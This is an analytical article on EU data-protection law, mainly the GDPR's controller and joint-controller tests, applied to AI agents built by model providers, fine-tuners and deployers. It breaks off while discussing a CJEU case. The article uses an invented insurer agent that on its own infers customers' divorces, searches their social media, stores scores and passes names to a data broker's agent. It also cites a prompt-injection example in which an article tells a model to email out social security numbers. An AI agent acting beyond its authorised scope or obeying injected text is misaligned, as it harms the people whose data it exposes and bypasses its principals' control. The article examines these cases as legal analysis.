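# Who sets the purposes of an AI agent built and run by several parties: EU joint-controllership law applied to model providers, fine-tuners, deployers and agents

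## How an AI agent receives its goals, and what data protection law asks

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over several steps using tools such as databases, web browsers and email. Often one company trains the underlying model, another adapts it, and a third deploys the agent. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how they may use personal data. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of using the data. This test is easiest to apply when an organisation chooses a goal and then collects data to achieve it. With an agent, the decision to collect data can result from the software's own planning, after several companies and people have helped to shape the goal.

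Take an insurer. Company A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Company B trains that model further on insurance service work, a step known as fine-tuning, and sells the result. Insurer C deploys B's version as an agent with access to its customer records and the web, and gives it the goal "cut policy cancellations this quarter". An employee of C starts a run. The agent then:

1. reads customers' contact histories;
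2. infers which customers are divorcing;
3. looks those customers up on social media;
4. stores a score for each of them, for use in later runs;
5. sends their names to an agent that belongs to a data broker, to get more data about them.

C connected the agent to the contact histories, so step 1 would surprise nobody there. But nobody at A, B or C wrote down, asked for or approved steps 2 to 5. The agent can take those steps without any malfunction. Couples who separate plausibly drop or split their joint policies, so an agent that searches for likely cancellations has a reason to search for divorces.

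The case is invented, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service among the most common uses of agents, with systems that retrieve order histories, process refunds and modify orders. The paper describes a distinguishing feature of agents: they break a high-level goal into sub-tasks, decide their order and carry out the intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It dismisses as science fiction a system that changes its own goals free of any outside control. C's agent, by contrast, keeps C's goal throughout and chooses only how to reach it.

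### Where goals enter

The sentence that C typed is one of six places from which an agent's aims can come.

A's training is the earliest, and it gives the model general habits, such as how much to infer beyond the wording of a request, when to stop and ask, and what to refuse. Leading providers now write down the behaviour they want and train towards it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution". Fortune (2026) reported that during training Claude uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own answers, so that Anthropic does not rely on human feedback alone. Training also instils behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models depart from the document. Training can lag behind the text or inadvertently teach something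 inconsistent with it, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Training could give A's model a tendency to look for the private causes behind a business figure, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether A intended it.

B's fine-tuning works the same way on a narrower range of tasks. Suppose B's training examples reward the model for spotting customers who are about to leave and finding out why. The model then tends to do this in every deployment, even though its instructions don't mention it.

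The deployer's standing instructions, which practitioners usually call the system prompt, come next. The agent receives them at the start of every run, and they include C's goal. Such prompts tend to be dry. For example, Lawfare quotes one that Anthropic wrote for Claude Opus 4.5, which tells the model to leave out bullet points and bold type when a person asks for that. Companies can rewrite their prompts from one day to the next, and while Anthropic has shared its own, other labs keep theirs private. Finding out later what an agent's instructions were on a given day therefore depends on the company having kept a copy.

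The user's request may add nothing ("start"), narrow the task ("motor policies only") or introduce a new aim. In some products the user supplies the whole goal. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that people give goals, along with limits on what the agents may do on their own.

The agent also reads text as it works, such as the contact histories, the social media pages and the reply from the broker's agent. A language model receives this text in the same form as its instructions, so it can follow a stranger's sentence as if it were an instruction. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity tips and asks for a summary. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and send any matches to an outside address. OpenAI wants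 the model to draft the summary and check whether the user also wanted the emails searched and sent.

The agent's own plan comes last, and steps 2 to 5 first appear in it. C may not be able to see how the agent forms this plan. OpenAI warns in the same document that developers may not receive the model's hidden reasoning and may not know about messages that OpenAI has inserted into the input.

### Whose instruction prevails

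These sources can conflict, and both providers publish rules on how the model should respond when that happens. OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

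This rests on an order of authority that OpenAI calls the chain of command. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 version has six levels. The table applies them to the insurer example, assuming company A uses OpenAI's rules.

| Level, highest first | Who writes it | In the insurer example |
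|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | A's fixed rules, which B and C cannot lift |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it inserts | A's rules for one product or type of user |
| Developer | The customer who builds on the model; some defaults from OpenAI | C's goal, and any standing instructions from B |
| User | The person at the keyboard; some defaults from OpenAI | The employee's request |
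| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults that context alone can displace | Tone and format |
| No authority | Tools, web pages, quoted text, the model itself | Contact histories, social media pages, the broker's reply, the agent's plan |

OpenAI's term for what most people call C's system prompt is "developer message". OpenAI uses "system" for the provider's own level of instructions.

Instructions from a higher level override those from a lower one, and at the same level a later message overrides an earlier one. So A can overrule C, and C can overrule its employee. Text from tools and web pages has no authority unless someone higher up has told the model to follow it. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults, which users and developers can change. A can therefore forbid a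 great deal, but the positive aim of reducing cancellations still comes from C.

The table has no row for fine-tuning because the chain of command ranks pieces of text, while B mainly contributes by changing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. B can therefore change how the model handles everyone's instructions without giving it any instruction to rank.

The agent's plan is the other awkward entry because it has no authority, yet is the immediate source of four of the five steps. In the 2025 version, OpenAI addressed this by limiting the model to goals that the applicable instructions entail. For longer tasks, the model and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money spent, data accessed) and when the model must pause for approval. OpenAI calls this the scope of autonomy. The model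 must not go beyond it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, and must hold any other agents to which it delegates work to the same scope.

Read strictly, the goal of C's agent, "cut policy cancellations", does not entail finding out who is divorcing, since an insurer can cut cancellations in other ways. But OpenAI also accepts that agents have to fill in missing details, because confirming every step would often be impractical, and if C never drew up a scope, the agent has little more than the goal to go on. Step 5 departs most clearly from OpenAI's text, which lists tool requests that carry sensitive user data, and delegation to another agent, among the side effects that a model should keep to a minimum.

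Mowshowitz found that in the October 2026 version OpenAI had moved the section on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an assessment that it changes little in practice. OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. Under that note, if C had banned purchases from data brokers, its agent would not have been allowed to ask a second agent to make them.

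All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document is good evidence of what a provider wanted but weaker evidence of why a particular agent acted as it did.

Anthropic's arrangement is looser. The company describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for Claude, with which all its other guidance and training should be consistent. Claude takes instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its models, and users. Operators can shape Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can direct it within the limits that operators set. Anthropic also issues narrower guidelines, for instance on medical advice or tool integrations. It wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.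 Claude should give weight to the interests of third parties, who are not principals, but does not work on their instructions. C's divorcing customers would be in roughly that position.

The larger difference from OpenAI is how much Anthropic leaves to the model. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rule Anthropic might have written, and to find the best action in cases the rules would not anticipate. Mowshowitz also sees OpenAI as relying on rules of action and Anthropic as emphasizing character. The more a provider relies on trained judgment, the more an agent's choice of steps depends on its training, and the less of that choice anyone can learn from its instructions.

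Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits Anthropic with openly acknowledging an uncomfortable point, that its own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. But Shany finds that the constitution gives little detail on how it is used in training, and that it is unclear about where the narrower guidelines come from and how they rank against one another. That criticism matters for an insurer in C's place, which would have to work out from outside which of its provider's rules were shaping its agent. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

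### What turns on being the controller

A ranking of instructions determines which ones the model should follow when they conflict, but responsibility under the GDPR depends on who decided what the data were for. Working that out requires a few defined terms.

*Personal data* are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (Article 4(1)). This includes guesses, whether or not they are true, such as a guess that a customer is "probably divorcing". *Processing* is anything done with personal data, such as collecting, reading, inferring, storing or sending them (Article 4(2)), so each of the agent's five steps includes at least one processing operation.

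The *controller* is the person or body that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing (Article 4(7)). The purpose is why the data is used, and the means are how. Only the controller may decide the more important means, such as which data to use and for how long. A *processor* is a separate person or body that processes personal data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions (Article 4(8)), such as a firm that runs another company's payroll. Two or more controllers that together determine the purposes and means of the same processing are *joint controllers* (Article 26). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted this category broadly.

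The label matters because the controller has the heaviest duties. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the regulation as starting from a presumption that using personal data is illegal unless the use has a sound basis. Article 6 lists the possible bases, including consent, the performance of a contract and the controller's legitimate interests. The purpose has to be set first, because nobody can tell whether a basis fits without knowing what the data are for. This requirement has constitutional rank, since Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the processing of personal data only "for specified purposes". C may well have a sound basis for reading contact histories to serve its customers, but inferring their divorces needs a separate justification, which the controller has to provide.

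The controller must also tell people what it is doing with their data and why. If it did not get the data from the person concerned, as in steps 3 and 5, it must generally tell them within a month (Article 14). A company that does not know its agent took those steps will not send the notice. People can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, object to the use or have the data erased. To use these rights, a customer who learns about the score from step 4 needs to know whether to write to A, B or C.

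Fines for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 83). Hoofnagle and colleagues expect the largest fines to follow serious wrongdoing rather than accidents.

A processor has narrower duties than a controller. It must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and accept a contract that limits what it may do with the data. Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that the controller has to vet its service providers and impose those limits. C must therefore supervise B if B is its processor. If B is a controller, it needs its own legal basis for the processing, and C's customers can bring their requests to B directly.

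The EU's AI Act assigns its own roles, which do not settle who sets an agent's purposes. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on somebody else's general-purpose model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, with different duties for the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. These roles depend on who supplies a product and who uses it, so a provider under the AI Act can be a controller, a processor or neither under the GDPR.

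The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies a closely related law, puts controller and processor responsibilities in the supply chain first on its list of new data protection risks from agentic AI. The list also includes purposes set too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks, and agents that process more personal information than their instructions require. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agentic AI that they develop, deploy or integrate. An organisation therefore cannot blame the software, but this does not settle which organisation is responsible in the insurer example, where all three activities take place.

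We therefore have to ask which party determined the purpose of each step. For step 1 the natural answer is C. For the other steps, there is an argument against every candidate. C wanted fewer cancellations and may never have thought about divorce. A and B shaped the dispositions that made the inference likely, but neither had heard of these customers. The employee only started the run. The broker did not ask for the names, though it may have its own uses for them once they arrive. The agent generated steps 2 to 5, but it cannot be the controller because Article 4(7) reserves that role for a person or body, and software is neither.

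## The difference between a purpose and a means

To find out who set the purpose of the agent's steps, we need to know what counts as a purpose. The fullest official answer is in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the authorities that investigate and fine companies read the law.

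The EDPB starts from the same contrast between "why" and "how", and uses a dictionary definition of purpose, "an anticipated outcome that is intended or that guides your planned actions". To find the controller of a particular operation, an investigator asks why it is happening and who decided that it should happen for that purpose. The controller must decide both the purpose and the means. A processor can never determine the purpose, but it may make some decisions about the means.

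### Which means belong to the controller

If every decision about means turned a company into a controller, a payroll firm that picked its own software would count as one. The EDPB avoids this by reserving only some decisions to the controller. It calls these the *essential means*, because they are closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing:

- which types of data to process;
- whose data to process;
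- how long to process them;
- who may have access to them.

The *non-essential means* are practical matters, such as hardware, software and detailed security measures, which a processor may decide itself. In the EDPB's payroll example, the employer specifies whom to pay, how much, by what date, how long to store the data and what to disclose to the tax authority. The payroll firm chooses the software and decides which of its own staff get access. It remains a processor as long as it stays within the employer's instructions.

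Under this list, a processor could have made very few of the choices that the insurer's agent made. When the agent inferred which customers were divorcing and looked them up on social media, it chose which data to process. The social media pages probably also contained data about spouses and friends, so the agent processed more people's data too. It decided how long to keep data when it stored a score for later runs, and who could access data when it sent names to the broker's agent. The order of the steps and the choice of search tool were perhaps non-essential. So even if everything the agent did was only a means to C's goal, most of those means were ones that a controller has to decide.

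Two examples about market research show how much a client must decide to be a controller. In both, a company wants to know which consumers are likely to be interested in its products, and it receives only statistics. In the first, the company tells the researcher what information it wants and supplies the questions. The company is the controller, although it never sees any personal data, and the researcher is its processor. In the second, the researcher uses data it has already collected by its own methods and takes no instructions about which data to use. The researcher is the sole controller, and the company has no role under data protection law.

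C's one-sentence goal looks more like the hands-off request. An independent research company given C's question might well have been the controller for the divorce inferences, but C gave it to software running under its own authority, and software cannot be a controller. The EDPB's example of a marketing department may be a closer match. The department has considerable independence in deciding which customers to target and what data to use, but the company is still the controller because the campaign is part of its business and serves its purposes.

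### Facts over labels

A contract between A, B and C would probably state who is the controller. The EDPB accepts such a statement if there is no reason to doubt it. But a party that in fact decides why and how to process the data is a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor.

Weak bargaining power doesn't change this much. The EDPB describes a cloud storage provider that offers a standard service on take-it-or-leave-it terms. The customer is still a controller because it decided to use the service for its own purposes. The provider is a processor as long as it stores the data only on its customers' behalf. For ready-made services, however, the EDPB requires the provider to give the controller a detailed description of the service, and the controller must actively approve how the processing works. The provider may not later change the essential elements of the processing without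 the controller's approval.

An agent makes that condition hard to meet, because B can describe the agent's tools and the tasks it tends to do well, but not which data it will select next month. C could approve a description such as "finds ways to reduce cancellations", but would hardly know what it had approved, because the description leaves all four essential means open.

Ignorance is also a weak defence. According to the EDPB, an organisation that decides to process data can be a controller even if it did not deliberately target personal data, or wrongly believed that it was processing none. This covers mistakes about whether data are personal but does not quite cover C's position, since C knew that its agent would use customers' data but did not know which facts the agent would extract from them.

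### How the test developed

The 1995 Data Protection Directive defined the controller as the body that determines the purposes and means, and the GDPR kept that wording, as the National Law Review notes. Until 2018 the main guidance came from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that the EDPB replaced.

An early test came in 2006 with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed messages stored at SWIFT's American data centre, and SWIFT complied. SWIFT maintained that it was only a processor for the banks, but the Working Party disagreed in its Opinion 10/2006. SWIFT's management had set the standards for its services, decided where to put its data centres, and negotiated with the Treasury over the handover of data. These decisions went beyond what a processor may do,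 so the Working Party treated SWIFT as a controller, with the banks sharing responsibility. The case shows how a company that runs infrastructure for others can become a controller through its own decisions, even if its contracts describe it as a processor.

The Working Party set out the distinction between essential and non-essential means in Opinion 1/2010. Under that opinion, a party that determined the purpose was always a controller, while a party that determined the means was one only if it decided their essential elements. Under the EDPB guidelines that replaced the opinion, however, a controller "cannot settle with only determining the purpose" and must also make decisions about the means.

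The change of wording matters for C, which set a goal and left nearly everything else to the agent. Under the 2010 opinion, setting the purpose was enough to make C a controller. The newer sentence could mean that C is a controller that has neglected part of its job, or that C has not done enough to be a controller. The first reading seems better, because the EDPB wants "controller" interpreted broadly to avoid gaps in protection, and the second would let a company shed its duties by paying less attention.

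### How specific a purpose has to be

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this *purpose limitation*. The Article 29 Working Party's *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013) explains that people who give a company their data usually expect the company to use the data for certain things, and that there is value in honouring those expectations.

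The press release accompanied Opinion 03/2013, the Working Party's main guidance on the subject. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports its standard for a specified purpose: the description has to let people work out which kinds of processing the purpose covers and which it leaves out. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists four purposes that the Working Party considered usually too vague without more detail:

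- improving user experience;
- marketing purposes;
- IT security purposes;
- future research.

How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the context. The Working Party accepted that a controller could group related operations under one overall purpose, but warned against naming a single broad purpose to justify uses only remotely related to it.

"Cut policy cancellations this quarter" would probably fail this standard, because a customer who read it in a privacy notice could not tell whether it covered a phone call before renewal, a discount, or an inquiry into the customer's marriage. A purpose like "use complaints from the past year to identify motor customers with an unresolved problem, and call them before renewal" would pass more easily, because it clearly excludes inquiries into the marriage. It would also rule out much of what C bought an agent to do, which was to find causes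 of cancellation that C had not thought of.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, confirm that purpose limitation still applies when companies gather personal data from the web to train models. The EDPB suggests that controllers define precise collection criteria before they start. These guidelines concern training, so they don't cover an agent that looks people up while it works. An agent's search makes the same difficulty worse, because the agent may settle its criteria halfway through the task.

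### When a further purpose is compatible

A controller may sometimes use data for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. While the GDPR was still in draft, the Working Party wanted controllers to assess all relevant circumstances. It also criticised the draft Article 6(4), which would have created a very broad exception, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The final Article 6(4) is much closer to the Working Party's approach. Unless the person has consented to the new use or a suitable law provides for it, the controller must consider at least five factors.

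For example, C collected customers' contact histories to answer questions and handle complaints, but its agent used them to infer divorces.

- *The link between the purposes.* Keeping a customer has some connection with serving that customer. Investigating a marriage has much less.
- *The context of collection.* A customer who rang to change an address would not expect the insurer to draw conclusions about why.
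- *The nature of the data.* Divorce is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, which includes health and sexual orientation. But a contact history can contain such data, and the sex of a customer's spouse can reveal sexual orientation.
- *The possible consequences.* An offer made on the basis of the inference could reach a joint household and tell one spouse what the other was planning.
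- *Safeguards.* C had none for this use, because it did not know about it.

The new purpose would very likely be incompatible. Even the seemingly harmless first step, reading the histories to predict cancellations, is arguably a further purpose that C should have assessed before starting the agent.

The Court of Justice applied the same factors in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault. The Court read the factors as requiring a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one. It indicated that testing and correcting errors had such a link with performing customers' contracts, because errors could disrupt the service.

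The Court also said that compatibility needs to be tested only if the new purpose differs from the original one. This condition is easy to overlook and hard to apply. Digi could have described its error correction as a means of performing its contracts, leaving no new purpose to test. Similarly, if inferring divorces is only a means of cutting cancellations, the inference needs no compatibility test of its own, although C would still have to show that it was necessary and lawful.

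### The same step as purpose and as means

The difficulty is general, because aims form chains. C's agent infers divorces to find customers who may cancel. It finds those customers so that C can make them offers, and C makes the offers to keep its income up. Every aim between the first and the last is a purpose of the one before it and a means to the one after it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe examined this structure in *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down to operate a pump, which fills the water tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the man knows this, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe says he is performing one action with four descriptions. Each wider description gives the reason for the narrower one. He moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the residents. Anscombe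 writes that the last intention in the series "swallows up" the earlier ones.

A processing operation has the same structure, so what counts as its purpose depends on how far along the series we choose to go. The table applies this to step 2, in which the agent inferred the divorces.

| Purpose of step 2, from narrow to wide | What the divorce inference then is | Who chose that purpose |
|---|---|---|
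| To learn which customers are divorcing | The immediate result sought; reading the contact histories is the means | No person; it first appears in the agent's plan |
| To predict which customers will cancel | An essential means, since it is a choice of which data to use | B in general terms, if it trained the model for this; C at most by implication |
| To cut policy cancellations | A more remote means, but still a choice of which data to use | C, in writing |

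Each row describes the same step. On the narrow description, C can say that it never chose the purpose. On the middle one, B appears to have helped choose it, and on the wide one, only C appears to have chosen it. C would therefore prefer the narrow description, while A and B would prefer the wide one, which describes the step in terms of cancellations.

The law somewhat restricts how widely or narrowly a purpose can be described. At the wide end, the purpose can't be just "making money", because the EDPB does not count merely being paid for a service as a purpose of the processing. If it did, A, B and C would share a purpose in everything the agent did. At the narrow end, the inference remains the controller's decision even if it is called a means, because the choice of data is an essential means however the purpose is described.

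The wide description connects C to the step most clearly, but it is also the one most likely to be too vague under Article 5(1)(b). A company that sets a vague purpose is still a controller, though one that has breached that provision. Article 4(7) identifies who decided, while Article 5(1)(b) governs how specifically the controller had to state what it decided. If vagueness stopped a company from being a controller, companies could avoid that status by ignoring the requirement to be specific.

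The EDPB warns, though not in connection with agents, that the operations in a chain can look disconnected at "micro-level", each with its own purpose, and tells readers to check whether at "macro-level" they form one set of operations with a joint purpose. The agent's steps have five purposes when viewed separately, but together they have the one that C typed. The EDPB gives no rule for which view prevails when the two lead to different controllers. *Digi* gives some support to the micro-level view, since the Court treated error correction as a purpose in its own right, but in that case one company had made all the decisions and nobody disputed which company it was.

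Suppose the man at the pump doesn't care about the poison and is only doing his usual job for his usual pay. Anscombe allows that he might then be poisoning the residents knowingly but not intentionally. Roughly the same is true of a processor, which can know its client's purpose and serve it without adopting it. But Anscombe denies that the man could make this true just by telling himself so. The EDPB similarly holds that parties can't settle who is a controller just by saying so in a contract.

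The comparison fails because Anscombe's man knows that the water is poisoned, whereas C did not know that its agent was finding out who was divorcing. On Anscombe's account, people do not intentionally do what they are unaware of doing. If "determines the purposes" meant "intends, under that description", neither C nor anyone else would have determined the purpose of step 2. The EDPB instead looks for decisive influence over the processing, which a company can have without foreseeing every step. How much influence is enough depends on the Court's case law.

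### The AI Act's "intended purpose"

The AI Act also relies on purposes, but it determines them mostly from documents. Article 3(12) defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the Act as a product safety regulation, whereas the GDPR directly protects fundamental rights. This explains why the two laws use the word "purpose" so differently. A safety regulator needs to know what a product is for before anyone buys it, while a data protection authority needs to know why someone used a particular person's data, and that reason may have little to do with the use the provider documented.

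B could sell its agent as a tool for answering policyholders' questions, and that would be the agent's intended purpose under the AI Act. If C uses the agent to cut cancellations, that is C's purpose under the GDPR. If B instead promises in its brochure that the agent will find out why customers leave, the brochure helps determine the intended purpose under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the brochure would only be evidence of what B had decided, though fairly good evidence.

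Declared purposes also determine who has which duties. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and most of those duties fall on the provider. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk uses, so if C took B's agent and set it to price life policies, C would become the provider. B would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but it would have to cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

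This covers far fewer changes than the GDPR does. If C switches the agent from answering questions to reducing cancellations, C remains an ordinary deployer as long as the new use is not high-risk. But C must consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one under Article 6(4) of the GDPR.

Article 25 is also hard to apply when the agent makes the change. Suppose C asks only for fewer cancellations, and the agent begins to adjust life insurance premiums for customers it expects to lose. The system is now doing something on the high-risk list, although no document mentions it. Article 25 applies to a party that modifies the intended purpose, and it is unclear whether C does so by leaving the agent free to make such a change. The Act separately covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Providers of high-risk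 systems must therefore plan for some unintended uses, but this does little when the provider never classed its system as high-risk.

### Modified models and agents without a declared use

B's fine-tuning could also make it a provider of a general-purpose model, which has separate duties under the AI Act. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified one. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, B would have to use more than 10²⁵ on fine-tuning. If B can't find out A's figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for models in the Act's systemic-risk category and a third of 10²³ for others. A company that crosses the threshold has provider duties only for its modification.

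Most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so B would almost certainly stay below the line. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the amount of training, and even a little training can change what a model tends to look for. A few thousand examples that reward the model for finding out why customers leave could matter more to C's policyholders than a much larger run that improved its grammar. B's position under the GDPR therefore can't depend on this calculation.

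The idea of a declared purpose is hardest to apply to general agents. A provider may sell an agent that will "complete tasks for you" and let the customer choose the tasks. The AI Act recognises general-purpose AI systems, which can serve a variety of purposes, and Article 25 expressly covers changes to their intended purpose. But it is hard to tell when a customer has changed a purpose that was so open. A provider can set a clearer boundary by excluding high-risk uses in its terms, which shifts responsibility towards customers who cross it. Otherwise the only specific statement of purpose may be the sentence a user types, after the provider has written its documents.

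The GDPR handles this better in one respect, because it doesn't require the provider to have declared anything. But someone must still have decided why the processing takes place, and that decision can be as hard to find in a user's one-line request as in a provider's brochure.

### Pending changes

The EU has been revising both laws through two packages with confusingly similar names. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Among other changes, it postpones the duties for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Adds Fines Beyond GDPR's Ceiling*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most of these duties, so C would not yet face the full consequences of becoming a high-risk provider.

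The Digital Omnibus, the package that would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal. The governments of the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

The Commission's main proposed changes concern other parts of the GDPR. Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia list them in *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* as a narrower definition of personal data that depends on who holds them, looser rules on automated decisions, and easier conditions for using personal data to develop and operate AI. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments would keep the existing definition of personal data. The Commission's text would also treat further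 use for archiving, scientific research and statistics as compatible without the Article 6(4) assessment. That would not help C, whose agent scores individual customers so that C can act on the scores.

Guidance on how the two laws fit together is also unfinished. The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, reported in March that they would not wait for the legislative changes to be completed before issuing them. In June, Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, expected a draft soon and thought the final version could follow by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December. Pažereckaitė and colleagues list "supply chain responsibility" among the guidelines' topics, and the EDPB and the Commission would most naturally cover companies such as A, B and C there.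 For now, those companies have to work from the 2020 guidelines, whose examples involve payroll firms, call centres and cloud storage.

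## What counts as taking part in the decision: the Court of Justice on joint controllers

The GDPR does not specify how much influence makes an organisation a controller, so the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has to decide. The Court interprets the law in response to questions from national courts, which then apply its interpretation to the facts. Several of the findings below were therefore subject to checks by a court in Finland, Lithuania or Belgium. The earlier judgments concern the 1995 Directive, but the GDPR kept the Directive's definition of a controller.

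The broad reading of that definition starts with *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González found that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. Google argued that it was not the controller of the data in those notices, because it did not know which of the pages it indexed contained personal data and had no say over what the newspaper published. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen largely agreed in his non-binding opinion to the Court. He thought a controller had to know that it was handling a defined category of personal data and have some intention that related to them as personal data.

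The Court rejected this. Google decided why and how its search engine worked, so it was the controller of what the engine did with the notices, and the newspaper was separately responsible for publishing them. The Court read "controller" broadly because the law aims to give people "effective and complete protection". It also pointed out that a search engine can intrude on someone's life far more than any single page, because it gathers everything about a name into one list.

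Google's software, not an employee, picked out Costeja's debts under rules that Google had chosen, and the Court did not require anyone at the company to have known about it. But Google did know in general that its software would return whatever it found under a name. Insurer C knew much less about what its agent would look for.

### Influence without access to the data

Google was running its own software. It is harder to say who is a controller when an organisation influences processing that somebody else carries out.

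Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, advertised its courses on a Facebook "fan page", a public page that businesses use to present themselves. The page allowed Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices, even if they had no Facebook account (Mansoori, 2018). Facebook used the data partly to produce statistics about the page's audience, which it gave to the company in anonymous form. In 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to take the page down because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about the cookies. According to Silicon UK's *Court Finds Facebook Page Administrator ‘Jointly Responsible’ For Data Protection*, the company answered that the authority should have acted against Facebook, which had supplied the tracking service on non-negotiable terms.

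In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (June 2018), the Court held that a company running a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook. According to the Court's summary of its reasons, reproduced in IPPT's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the company could ask for figures on its visitors' ages, relationships, occupations, purchases and whereabouts, and so request the processing that produced them. It could then use the figures to decide where to make special offers or hold events. By setting these parameters, it took part in determining the purposes and means of the processing. Mondaq's *Administrators Of Fan Pages Are Data Controllers* adds that Facebook supplied filters that let an administrator choose the categories of people whose data Facebook would use. The company was a joint controller even though it only ever saw anonymous totals and the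 platform belonged to Facebook.

Two contributions by the company could explain this result. First, it had opened the page, without which Facebook would have had no visits to track there. Advocate General Yves Bot emphasised this contribution, arguing that the decision to create the page set off the processing and that the company could end it by closing the page. Second, the company had chosen criteria that affected what Facebook did with the data. The Court mentioned both but did not say whether either alone would have been enough.

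The difference matters to everyone who builds on other companies' services. If giving another company the opportunity to process data is enough, a great many organisations are joint controllers of processing they have no power to change, but far fewer are if they must also have made a choice that shapes the processing. The Court did set one limit. According to Mondaq, it remarked that merely using a social network would not make someone a joint controller of the network's processing.

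### Influence without instructions

Five weeks later, the Court decided a case about processing done by hand. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they met while preaching door to door, including their names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. They used the notes as a memory aid for later visits, without those people's knowledge or consent. In 2013 Finland's Data Protection Board prohibited the religious community from collecting data this way unless it complied with data protection law.

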